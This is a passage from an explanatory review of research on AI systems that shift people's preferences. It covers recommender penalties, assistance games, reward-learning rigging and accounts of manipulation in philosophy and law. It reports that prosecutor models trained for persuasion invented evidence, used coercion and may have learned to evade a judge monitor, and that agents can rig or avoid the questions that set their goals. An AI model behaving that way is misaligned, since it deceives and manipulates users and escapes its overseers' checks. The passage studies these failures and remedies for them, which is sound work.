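| Take the long way | Reward 1; task ends | Reward 1; task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; task ends |
| Barge | Person ends up in the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short way then scores 0, so the agent takes the long way, which scores 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent plans from the new situation and takes the short way.

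In this example, the designers could subtract 11 points for barging, which would reduce the ordinary agent's total to −1. But they would have to know in advance what to punish, and nobody has a complete list of the ways to make Alice easier to please. The example also shows that the remedy is limited, because it removes the agent's reason to push the person into the river without giving it a reason to pull them out.

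Farquhar and colleagues also tested the path-specific objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build users' loyalty. Interests changed more slowly than under the ordinary objective, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, whereas context swapping slowed the change only at first. Interests still shifted under the path-specific objective, and even a random recommender shifted them somewhat, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

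The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. They also imagine a user who finds radicalising posts the most interesting. A path-specific recommender gets no reward for radicalising this user, but may still show the posts because they are interesting. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the recommender can have an influence incentive without a control incentive, because every best-scoring policy may change the user even though the change doesn't raise the score.

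Clickbait is a more serious problem for this method, because the harm comes from how clickbait changes the reader. Cutting the path removes the penalty for damaging a person's trust along with the reward for exploiting their reactions. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, natural-shifts reward, which they consider similar to the path-specific objective, still favors clickbait because it scores later steps as if the reader had never become disillusioned. With the numbers above, five rounds of clickbait would score 50, while the reader's actual ratings would total only 22.

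Applying the method to real people would also be difficult. Designers need a diagram of what affects what, and somebody has to decide which parts are delicate. When an effect takes more than one step, experiments alone generally cannot isolate the contribution of a single path, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They would have to predict how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence.

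### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to learn such predictions from records that platforms already keep. They trained a neural network on the items each user saw and the ones they chose. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how users choose turns the estimate into a predicted click. Training improves the estimates by comparing predicted clicks with actual ones.

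The network can then forecast the effects of a recommender before anyone deploys it. The recommender selects some items, the network simulates the user's choice, and the researchers add the items and the choice to the user's history and repeat.

A forecast doesn't show which changes are acceptable, so Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes that designers trust not to be especially harmful. One crude option is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the natural shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if users could see everything available and choose for themselves. Nobody can observe that, so they approximate it with a recommender that shows random items.

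Their penalised system chooses recommendations to maximise the sum of three scores. The scores measure how well the recommendations suit the preferences the user actually develops, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. Recommendations that appeal only to someone the system has changed therefore score badly on two of the three.

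The researchers first tested this on simulated users whose preference dynamics they knew exactly. The one-step systems in the table maximise only the immediate score, while the long-horizon systems plan ahead.

| System | Engagement under induced preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
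| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. It had the highest engagement but the lowest combined score. With the penalty, the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, and users' preferences stayed closer to the safe shifts. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably find it hard to accept.

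The penalised system was trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise in that score is less impressive than it looks. The method also largely worked when the system had to learn from the network's imperfect forecasts, which is a better test. Under the true dynamics, the penalised system trained on these forecasts scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network overestimated the unpenalised system's score, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly.

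This is good evidence that a penalty can work when the system benefits from manipulation, but weak evidence about real platforms. The simulated users followed a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen worldviews, and the researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable to give the system a reason to manipulate them. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard for how preferences would develop naturally. If most of a platform's videos were angry political commentary, a random feed would show mostly that, and the resulting preferences would count as natural.

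### Having no reason to change people, or a reason to keep them the same

A system that gains nothing by changing people's preferences is different from one that gains by keeping them the same. Suppose Alice rates cooking videos 10 and cycling videos 0. After a friend introduces her to cycling, she rates cycling videos 10 and cooking videos 2.

A simplified penalty might add her current rating to her initial one. Cooking videos would then score 2 + 10 = 12 and cycling videos 10 + 0 = 10, so the system would show her cooking. If it could also revive her old enthusiasm, cooking videos would score 10 + 10 = 20. The penalty was meant to discourage manipulation, but here it rewards the system for undoing a change it didn't cause.

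A path-specific system that starts from Alice's present interests gives cycling 10 and cooking 2. It shows her cycling videos and earns nothing extra by reviving her interest in cooking. Farquhar and colleagues stress that they aim to remove the system's reason to control preferences, not to keep preferences constant. Carroll and colleagues likewise warn against systems that actively try to keep people's preferences static. Their natural-shifts term helps only if the forecast allows for influences such as Alice's friend.

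Neither approach is clearly safer. Removing the incentive lets Alice develop freely but also allows harmful side effects. Penalising all change discourages those side effects but can give the system a reason to resist her growth. Kanwal and Tran would set a firm limit on influence. One advantage over a penalty is that no gain in engagement can justify exceeding the limit.

### Penalising the method of persuasion

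Another option is to let a system change people's minds but penalise it for doing so dishonestly or coercively. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models with cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model being trained played the prosecutor, and another language model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed set of evidence, which made invented facts easier to spot. Over three rounds, the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction.

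When the juror started at 10%, training increased the average rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims also rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical argument was associated with larger shifts too, so the models could have persuaded the juror honestly, but they were not rewarded more for doing so than for persuading dishonestly.

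Telling the models which methods were unacceptable and training them on clean examples reduced the problem at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. Some models correctly listed the forbidden methods in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments. Wei and colleagues also taught the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used nearly as many unacceptable methods as before.

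Changing the reward worked better. A judge model checked for eleven methods, including false information, threats and encouraging dependency, and each one it found subtracted 0.3 points from the prosecutor's reward, so three would cancel the reward for taking the juror from 10% to complete certainty. The average number of unacceptable methods fell by 55–57%, or by 61–72% in models first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Training also improved persuasion much less than before, by 26–27% without those examples and 31–49% with them.

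The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and the remaining distortion is worrying because users often find it harder to notice than coercion. The measured improvement may also be overstated, because the same model played the juror and judged the arguments in both training and the final evaluation. The prosecutors may partly have learned to avoid its detection. The loan experiment shows that a model can hide information from a monitor, but the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding, which persisted even when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

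Wei and colleagues measured beliefs about guilt, and no human jurors took part, so the experiment does not show that such a penalty would protect people's preferences. With the penalty, developers don't need to predict what Alice would have wanted without the assistant, but they do need to know which methods are wrong. An assistant could soothe away her concern for her health with true, kindly worded remarks that break none of the eleven rules.

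## What if the person is still learning what they want?

Penalties and shorter horizons limit what a system can gain by changing someone's preferences, but developers still have to decide what to score. In an assistance game, they don't specify the person's goal in advance. The person and the system share one goal, which only the person knows at the start, and the system's job includes learning it.

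*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a human and a robot who receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the state of the world, what both of them do, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it observes the human's actions.

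Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human gains by teaching the robot what she wants. In one example, she can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she worked alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that took this as a sign that she strongly prefers paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

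A robot in this game also gains nothing by flattering the human, because its reward depends on θ and not on how the human rates its work. However, θ is "static" by definition here, whereas in the DR-MDP the system's actions could change it, so the game rules out by assumption what happened to Alice. An assistant built on it could still soothe away her worries in practice, and would then treat her burger orders as evidence of what she had wanted all along.

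### What it costs to assume a fixed goal

Suppose an assistant is trying to find out whether Alice prefers A or B. It starts with even odds and assumes that she picks the one she prefers 80% of the time. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each choice of B divides them by 4. After five choices of A followed by three of B, the odds are 4⁵⁻³ = 16 to 1, so the assistant is 94% sure that she prefers A.

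If Alice changed her mind after the fifth choice, the assistant is treating three correct choices as slips. She would have to choose B twice more to bring the assistant's estimate back to even odds between A and B. If she had chosen A every day for a year, it would take another year of choosing B every day to get there.

Allowing for change helps a great deal. Suppose the assistant had given a 1% chance to a switch from A to B after the fifth choice, and split the rest evenly between a lasting preference for A and one for B. After the same eight choices, it would put the probability of a switch at about 55%. But this calculation treats each choice as independent. One bad week could easily lead Alice to choose B three times without any lasting change in her preference, and the assistant would then be too quick to conclude that she no longer prefers A.

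A robot with strong initial expectations can also be impossible to correct in time, even if the goal never changes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns placing blocks. The person wants a shape in which the next block has to go at the side. The robot also considers another shape possible, in which the block can go at the side or on top, so a block at the side is only weak evidence for the shape she wants. If the robot starts out giving her shape a 30% chance, her move raises that to only 46%, so the robot goes on to build the other shape, and nothing she can do at that point will stop it.

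One proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top, where her goal would be clear, so the robot can tell from a block at the side which shape she wants. This assumption makes the robot easier to correct, but the person still has to know what she is building.

### Learning one's tastes by trying things

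People often don't know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who discovers her tastes through experience. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm and a robot decides which one to pull. She then sees the payoff, which stands for how much she enjoyed the result, but the robot sees only her requests.

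If Alice already knew her tastes and made only random slips in her requests, a robot could give her whatever she had requested most often, and it would make only a limited number of mistakes in expectation. Chan and colleagues prove that the same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose Alice rates her usual burger 6. She would rate salads 8 on average, but her first one is limp and she gives it a 4. If she always asks for whatever has pleased her most so far, she will keep asking for burgers. The robot will keep supplying them, and neither will find out that she would have liked salads more.

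Alice could have got stuck like this without an assistant. Help does more damage when she would otherwise have kept experimenting, because an assistant that assumes she already knows what she wants can mistake an experiment for an error and override it. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner choosing among four arms for 50 rounds, where each pull gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

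| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of her learning | Robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the best arm so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that just paid and leaves one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Tries each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
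| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Someone who repeats whatever she just liked learns poorly on her own, but she is the easiest to help because her next request always shows whether she liked the last result. With help, she did almost as well as the best unaided learner. A person whose choices clearly show her reactions may therefore be more useful to an assistant than one who chooses well.

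In a version where the robot could pull an arm itself or let the person choose, the trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that she could learn about them. It then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to like best. This is an attractive way to help someone who hasn't made up her mind, but it was tested with payoffs that never change, so trying something can only inform her. If eating salad ten times makes Alice fond of salad, the robot's experiments also influence her. Chan and colleagues tested no real people, and a robot with the wrong model of how someone learns sometimes led to worse results than having no robot.

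### Steering what the system learns

A system that acts while it is still learning its goal may be able to influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and scores 10, while the doctor's scores 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants a high score will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the score by one point under either goal.

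Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, the agent cannot shift the goal it expects to learn. More exactly, let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and let E[*R* | *h*] be the average reward function that the process assigns after *h*. The process is unriggable if

Σ *P*(*h* | *π*) · E[*R* | *h*], summed over all *h*,

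is the same for every policy *π* the agent might follow, and remains so from any later point onward.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which world it is in. If *μ* is a possible world, then

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) · *P*(*μ* | *h*), summed over all *μ*.

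Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose each parent independently has a one-half chance of saying "banker". The child cannot rig the result, because the chance is the same whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's goal depends on which one the child asks, not on any fact about the world.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can describe a larger set of possible worlds in which an uninfluenceable process gives the same average goals, and therefore the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the substitute goals can be strange. In the parents' case, one of them is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. An unriggable process can even let an agent reverse its goal. For example, a coin decides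 whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with that colour. If it can swap the goals before the toss, so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins, each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

They then built the career example as a small grid. The agent starts one step from money and one step from a stethoscope, in opposite directions. The father is one step away and the mother is two, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Until the agent asks someone, it gives each goal equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

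| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
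| They agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The case in the second row is the most worrying for assistants. The agent can predict the answer, but its goal would change only if it heard the answer, so it avoids asking. Similarly, an assistant that updated its goal only when Alice answered a question might do better by never asking whether she still wanted to eat well.

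The other agent is an example of a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling a machine to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if the machine had never been switched on. The machine can write its own note, but that won't reveal what the person would have written. Path-specific objectives use a similar comparison with a world where the system had no influence.

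For someone still learning what she wants, this protection has the same drawback as natural-shifts reward, because it leaves out whatever she learns by talking to the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice can correct the assistant, it can gain by influencing her.

### Larger games and changing preferences

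For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant learns to predict the person's goal and next actions, then uses those predictions to search for helpful moves. A simulated player needed about 245 actions to complete 90% of a house alone, and 179 to complete slightly more with the assistant. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

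The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others. But each player worked from a fixed blueprint, so a broken block never meant that the player had changed their mind. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a set task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would then not be rewarded for fooling the user. But because the task description stays fixed, this setup would not account for a chatbot changing what a real user wants.

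*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward. Her preferences can change in any way that doesn't depend on what happens in the game. For example, Alice might want soup in winter and salad in summer, whatever her assistant does.

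Under that condition, they give efficient algorithms for both players. The benchmark is about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over *T* rounds, the players' total shortfall from this benchmark grows no faster than roughly *T*³ᐟ⁴, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as about √*T*. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty.

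The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose Alice can have any of three preferences but has only two signals, and the assistant earns a point when it guesses her preference correctly. In hindsight, a fixed code that covered the two most common preferences would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who sets her preferences after studying the earlier rounds can always pick one that Alice and the assistant will get right at most half the time. They then score at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play. That comparison uses the full hindsight total, which is a stricter benchmark than 63% of it. With ten preferences and nine signals, the pair falls short even of the 63% benchmark.

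An assistant that influences Alice belongs in this second setting, because what it says in March may affect what she wants in June. The impossibility proof means that the guarantee no longer covers her, but it doesn't show that her assistant must fail. The proof assumes an opponent who picks the worst possible preferences, and Alice isn't trying to defeat her assistant.

The benchmark also shares a weakness with real-time reward. It takes the sequence of preferences as given, so an assistant that made Alice love burgers in the first week and brought her burgers for the rest of the year would score well.

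### Noticing that someone has changed

An assistant has to notice new preferences before it can adapt to them. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some of the users' preferences change after a life event. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't say at the time that her preference has changed. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, which usually include one that fits her old preference.

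The best of the 25 models in the main test answered 52.8% of questions correctly. When models got questions about changed preferences wrong, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both gaps are consistent but small, so most of the difficulty is in working out what a user prefers at all. Scores are also low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

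They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions, and the models scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points compared with giving them the relevant conversations alone, which is a good reason for an assistant to ask users about such changes.

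Guessing would be risky, because most life events don't change people's preferences much. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they were planning, such as a trip, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the 470 events analysed were followed by a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise. The simulated changes come from events in users' lives, not from the assistant, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise its own influence.

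### Training people to give the expected feedback

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's feedback to fit a learning algorithm's assumptions, rather than improve the algorithm as researchers usually do. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple driving game, showed them pairs of short routes, and asked which route in each pair was better.

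An algorithm might assume that people prefer the route that collects more points, or the one that shows better decisions. These can differ, as when someone wins the lottery, which is a good result even though buying the ticket was probably a bad decision. An algorithm that assumes people use one standard when they use the other will learn the wrong reward function.

Showing participants the relevant number for each route, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices toward the intended standard. When participants trained in one game and then judged another, the training still had an effect for points but not for decision quality, perhaps because calculating decision quality was tiring. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly toward points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not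 significantly shift them toward decision quality. These changes usually helped the algorithm learn a better reward function, although training people to count points made the reward function worse in one experiment. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the test that displayed the numbers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible for a game in which the researchers had assigned the scores, but less so for questions people haven't settled, because asking in a different way can produce a different preference. If a company trained Alice to rate her assistant by how she felt after each reply, she might give more consistent ratings but also come to care less about how its advice affected her health.

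## What separates legitimate influence from manipulation, and can it be tested?

Suppose Alice plans to quit a secure job that exhausts her, and talks the plan over with a chatbot most evenings for three weeks. The chatbot gives her accurate figures about her rent and savings. It often mentions two of her friends who regretted quitting, but never a third who was glad to have quit. It also remarks that Alice's colleagues would struggle without her. Alice decides to stay, and after a while she no longer wants to leave. The chatbot's developer had trained it to keep conversations going, and people who are unhappy at work talk to it longer.

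Everything the chatbot told Alice was true, and a good friend might have said much of it. Many people would still feel uneasy if they learned about the third friend or the training. Philosophers have tried to explain such unease by defining manipulation, but every definition so far has counterexamples.

### Five accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main accounts of manipulation. One holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. This fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but misses most everyday manipulation. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it a good deal. Widening the account to cover all non-rational influence makes it too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body may influence a smoker without telling them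 anything new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This helps explain why feeds and chatbots cause concern, since users rarely see how they work. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

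On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A false belief falls short, and so does fear out of proportion to the danger or attention fixed on a minor point. Trickery doesn't require lying. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. But the account has trouble with emotional blackmail. If a friend will sulk for a week unless you cancel a trip, you may understand the situation perfectly and still cancel. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Michael Klenk, argues that the account "fails where it matters most", though it grants that trickery explains many standard cases.

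The sulking friend fits a fourth account, which defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. But this account leaves out Shakespeare's Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him, by planting a handkerchief to make him suspicious. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

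Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about reasons. They use whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what they want. This account suits machines well because it doesn't require malice. An algorithm that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the ones that sell is careless in this sense. But the account may be too broad. A job applicant who wears a good suit because suits impress interviewers may not care whether the suit is a reason to hire him, and few people would call that manipulation.

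Shlomo Cohen concludes that no definition of manipulation will work, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clear cases. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need to agree on a definition, because we can identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is objectionable. Barnhill's approach seems better for Alice's chatbot, since leaving out the third friend and making Alice feel guilty about her colleagues prompt different complaints.

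Calling something manipulation also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman is tempted to return to an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may have acted rightly on balance, though honest persuasion would have been better.

### When a change of values is legitimate

Alice changed her decision and then what she wanted. In *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. The series it belongs to, *The Value Change Problem*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second danger is easy to overlook. If Alice was coming to care more about her free time than her career, the chatbot may have prevented a legitimate change.

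Ammann judges a change in values by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. In Ammann's examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. Legitimacy depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

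This standard doesn't rely on the changed person's approval, which a successful manipulator can also obtain. But some changes are legitimate even though people can't turn back. People can't stop halfway through becoming parents, for example, but the change is legitimate if they chose it freely. Ammann accepts that the standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without giving them a way to back out. Ammann thinks abandoning the standard would risk much worse outcomes, but offers it only as a starting point.

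Applied to Alice, the accounts disagree, and each makes a different fact decisive.

| Account | Did the chatbot act wrongly? | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason | Probably not, since Alice thought it over for weeks | Counting any appeal to guilt as bypassing reason |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she couldn't easily have noticed the selection | Telling her about the third friend and the training |
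| Trickery | Yes, if she came to overestimate the risk of quitting | Evidence that her estimate was accurate |
| Pressure | Yes, if guilt made leaving harder | Dropping the subject of her colleagues |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if it mentioned whatever kept her talking | Training that rewarded helping her see the relevant reasons |
| Legitimate value change | Partly, because she could stop talking but couldn't see what was changing her | A request from Alice to argue against her plan |

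### Four features to look for in a machine

Most of these accounts began with human manipulators, who have intentions, but a chatbot may have none in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several responses to this problem, including dropping the requirement of intent, saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and attributing the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues instead break manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and ask how researchers could measure each.

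An *incentive* exists if a behaviour raises the score that the system receives in training. To look for one in Alice's case, an auditor would examine what the company rewarded and whether users who quit their jobs talk to the chatbot less afterwards. Examining the score isn't enough, because a language model can also learn to imitate the manipulation in novels and online arguments, even if nothing rewards the result.

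Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. In one version, which Hal Ashton based on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish for a language model, because researchers can't yet reliably read its expectations from its internal workings.

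Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Developers could retrain a copy of Alice's chatbot on simulated users who talk more after quitting. If the copy began to encourage people to quit, that would be good evidence that the original advice depended on what prolonged conversations rather than on what suited Alice. The test would be expensive, and its reliability would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

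*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed, but asking encourages them to say they did. Users may also be wrong about how the system works, which even its designers may not fully understand. A rougher measure is how well users can predict what the system will do.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Nagging fits neither category, since a parent nagged by a teenager knows about the influence and doesn't welcome it, but remains free to refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness more cautiously, as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

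*Harm* means the person would have been better off without the influence. To know whether the chatbot harmed Alice, we would need to know what she would have done otherwise and whether to judge the result by her old values or her new ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest basing the judgment on what users say they want. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

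Leaving harm out of the definition can make it too broad. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include a maths tutoring program. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can knowingly ask for this kind of influence.

### What companies and the law forbid

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. It permits Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. Appeals to emotion or self-interest must be accurate and relevant, and Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The document also says that something is probably wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects that the person would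 be upset to find out.

Alice would probably be upset to learn about the third friend, so the chatbot's omission would fail this test. But the test depends on the model recognising its own influence, and training could give it a habit of mentioning discouraging examples that it is unaware of and so can't disclose. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany raises the separate concern that the constitution contains little about how Anthropic uses it in training and avoids some hard questions, such as what happens when loyalty to the company conflicts with the commitment to build trust in the information people rely on.

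OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. In the 2025 versions, steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. The omission of the third friend closely matches that description. But the rule depends on the assistant having an agenda, and Alice's chatbot may have only tendencies that training happened to reward.

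In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. This threshold helps decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether an individual conversation is manipulative. A chatbot that keeps many people in jobs they would have left might also fall well below it.

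The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these rules with the force of law. Article 5 has prohibited certain AI practices since February 2025, and its ban on manipulation has four parts:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
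- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also applies only when there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act seems to require intent, but the Act also covers techniques that only have a distorting effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written when the law was a draft, proposed identifying purposeful techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, with intent defined so that a machine could have it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take a partly similar approach. The provider need not have intended the manipulation, so the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques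 from its data or from human feedback. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

Alice would have a weak case. She would have to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to decide, that she would otherwise have quit, and that keeping a secure job did her significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, which helps in cases of gradual influence. But the ban doesn't cover a system that changes what someone values unless the change leads to an identifiable decision and significant harm.

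### How researchers measure manipulation

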